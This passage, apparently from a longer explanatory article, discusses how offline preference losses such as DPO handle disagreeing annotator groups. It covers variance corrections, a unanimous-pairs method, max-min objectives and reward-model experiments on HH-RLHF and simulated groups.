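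DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO may treat a divided population differently, but anonymous labels are not enough to determine how much each group cares, whichever method is used. This limits the claims anyone can make for a particular loss.

### Losses built for disagreement

Even a little information about who gave each label can help explain why annotators disagree. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons. If every annotator has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, about 49% of those asked twice will choose it both times. If 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest never do, 70% will choose it both times. Pooled data can't distinguish these explanations, but two labels from each person can, as long as people judge afresh each time.

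Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to correct DPO. DPO in effect assumes that the average annotator's choice probability equals σ of the average reward gap, which fails when groups differ widely. Their correction adds a term for the variance v of the reward gap between annotators:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) ≈ σ(g) + (α/2)·σ″(g)·v,

where g is the average gap and α sets the strength of the correction. In the summary example, the average gap between medium and short is −1/3. Ordinary DPO would expect medium summaries to win 42% of the time with that gap. With α = 1 and the true variance, the corrected formula predicts 49%, close to the actual 50.3%.

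The remaining error is large enough that, with α = 1, the corrected loss still ranks medium summaries slightly first in this example. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups, however, α = 1 was enough to change the responses DPO favored from the compromise to those with the highest average reward, and larger values strengthened the effect.

If every group labels every pair and each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, a loss can recover the average reward exactly. The method from Shirali and colleagues keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree and applies DPO with β multiplied by the number of groups. It works because the odds that all groups prefer one response rather than the other depend on the sum of their reward gaps. In the summary example, all three groups choose medium over short 2.5% of the time and short over medium 6.9% of the time. The short summary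 therefore wins 73% of the unanimous pairs, as its higher average reward implies.

But the groups are unanimous on only 9% of those pairs, so the method discards the other 91%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this general form can recover the average reward only if it discards every pair on which the groups disagree. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the dataset with the result. A developer could then use any offline loss, but would have to train and store more models.

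Other methods try to discover the groups. EM-DPO learns each group's share of users and a policy for each group. Shirali and colleagues, who discuss it as the closest work to theirs, note that it is complex, has no guarantees and needs further assumptions to identify the groups. It would also struggle with a dataset that has only one comparison per person, since a single choice is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to.

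Some developers would rather protect the worst-off group than maximize the average, an approach known as max-min. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons can't support this choice. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its comparisons but can change which group is worst off. Among rules that combine the groups' rewards separately for each response, they prove that only a weighted sum avoids this problem.

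The proof does not rule out a group-robust objective that minimizes the largest regret, where a group's regret is the gap between its best possible reward and the reward it gets. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves this gap unchanged. The developer still has to know or infer the groups to use such an objective. The researchers acknowledge that the choice between such rules is a social and political question.

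### Tests with human labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models estimated a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Hidden context explained more of the estimated variation in scores when the two kinds of label were mixed. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in the combined data, compared with 89% in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data.

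The models were also tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it identified the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
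| Ordinary | combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious | combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version judges each response by the low end of its estimated range of scores, which penalizes responses that the two sets of annotators would score differently. Without that caution, the model that estimated a range preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement therefore came from the developer's decision to be cautious, which is a value judgment.

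People labeled the data in this test, but they disagreed mostly because of their instructions, so the test doesn't show what happens when annotators with the same instructions have different values. It also doesn't compare offline preference losses, because it used reward models.

Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, with DPO on HH-RLHF prompts and responses. They replaced the human labels with those of three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The model's implicit reward agreed with the groups' average reward on 67.4% of test pairs under ordinary DPO and 71.7% under the unanimous-pairs method. This comparison favors the unanimous-pairs method because the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three groups agreed. A developer with real annotators could not do that and would have far fewer pairs to train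 on.

None of these experiments trained models with several offline losses on the choices of real people who disagree. PRISM would be a good dataset to start with because it records which annotator made each choice and covers controversial topics. A researcher could train models with DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on the same PRISM comparisons, bring them to the same KL divergence, and measure how often each one gives the answer that a minority of annotators preferred.
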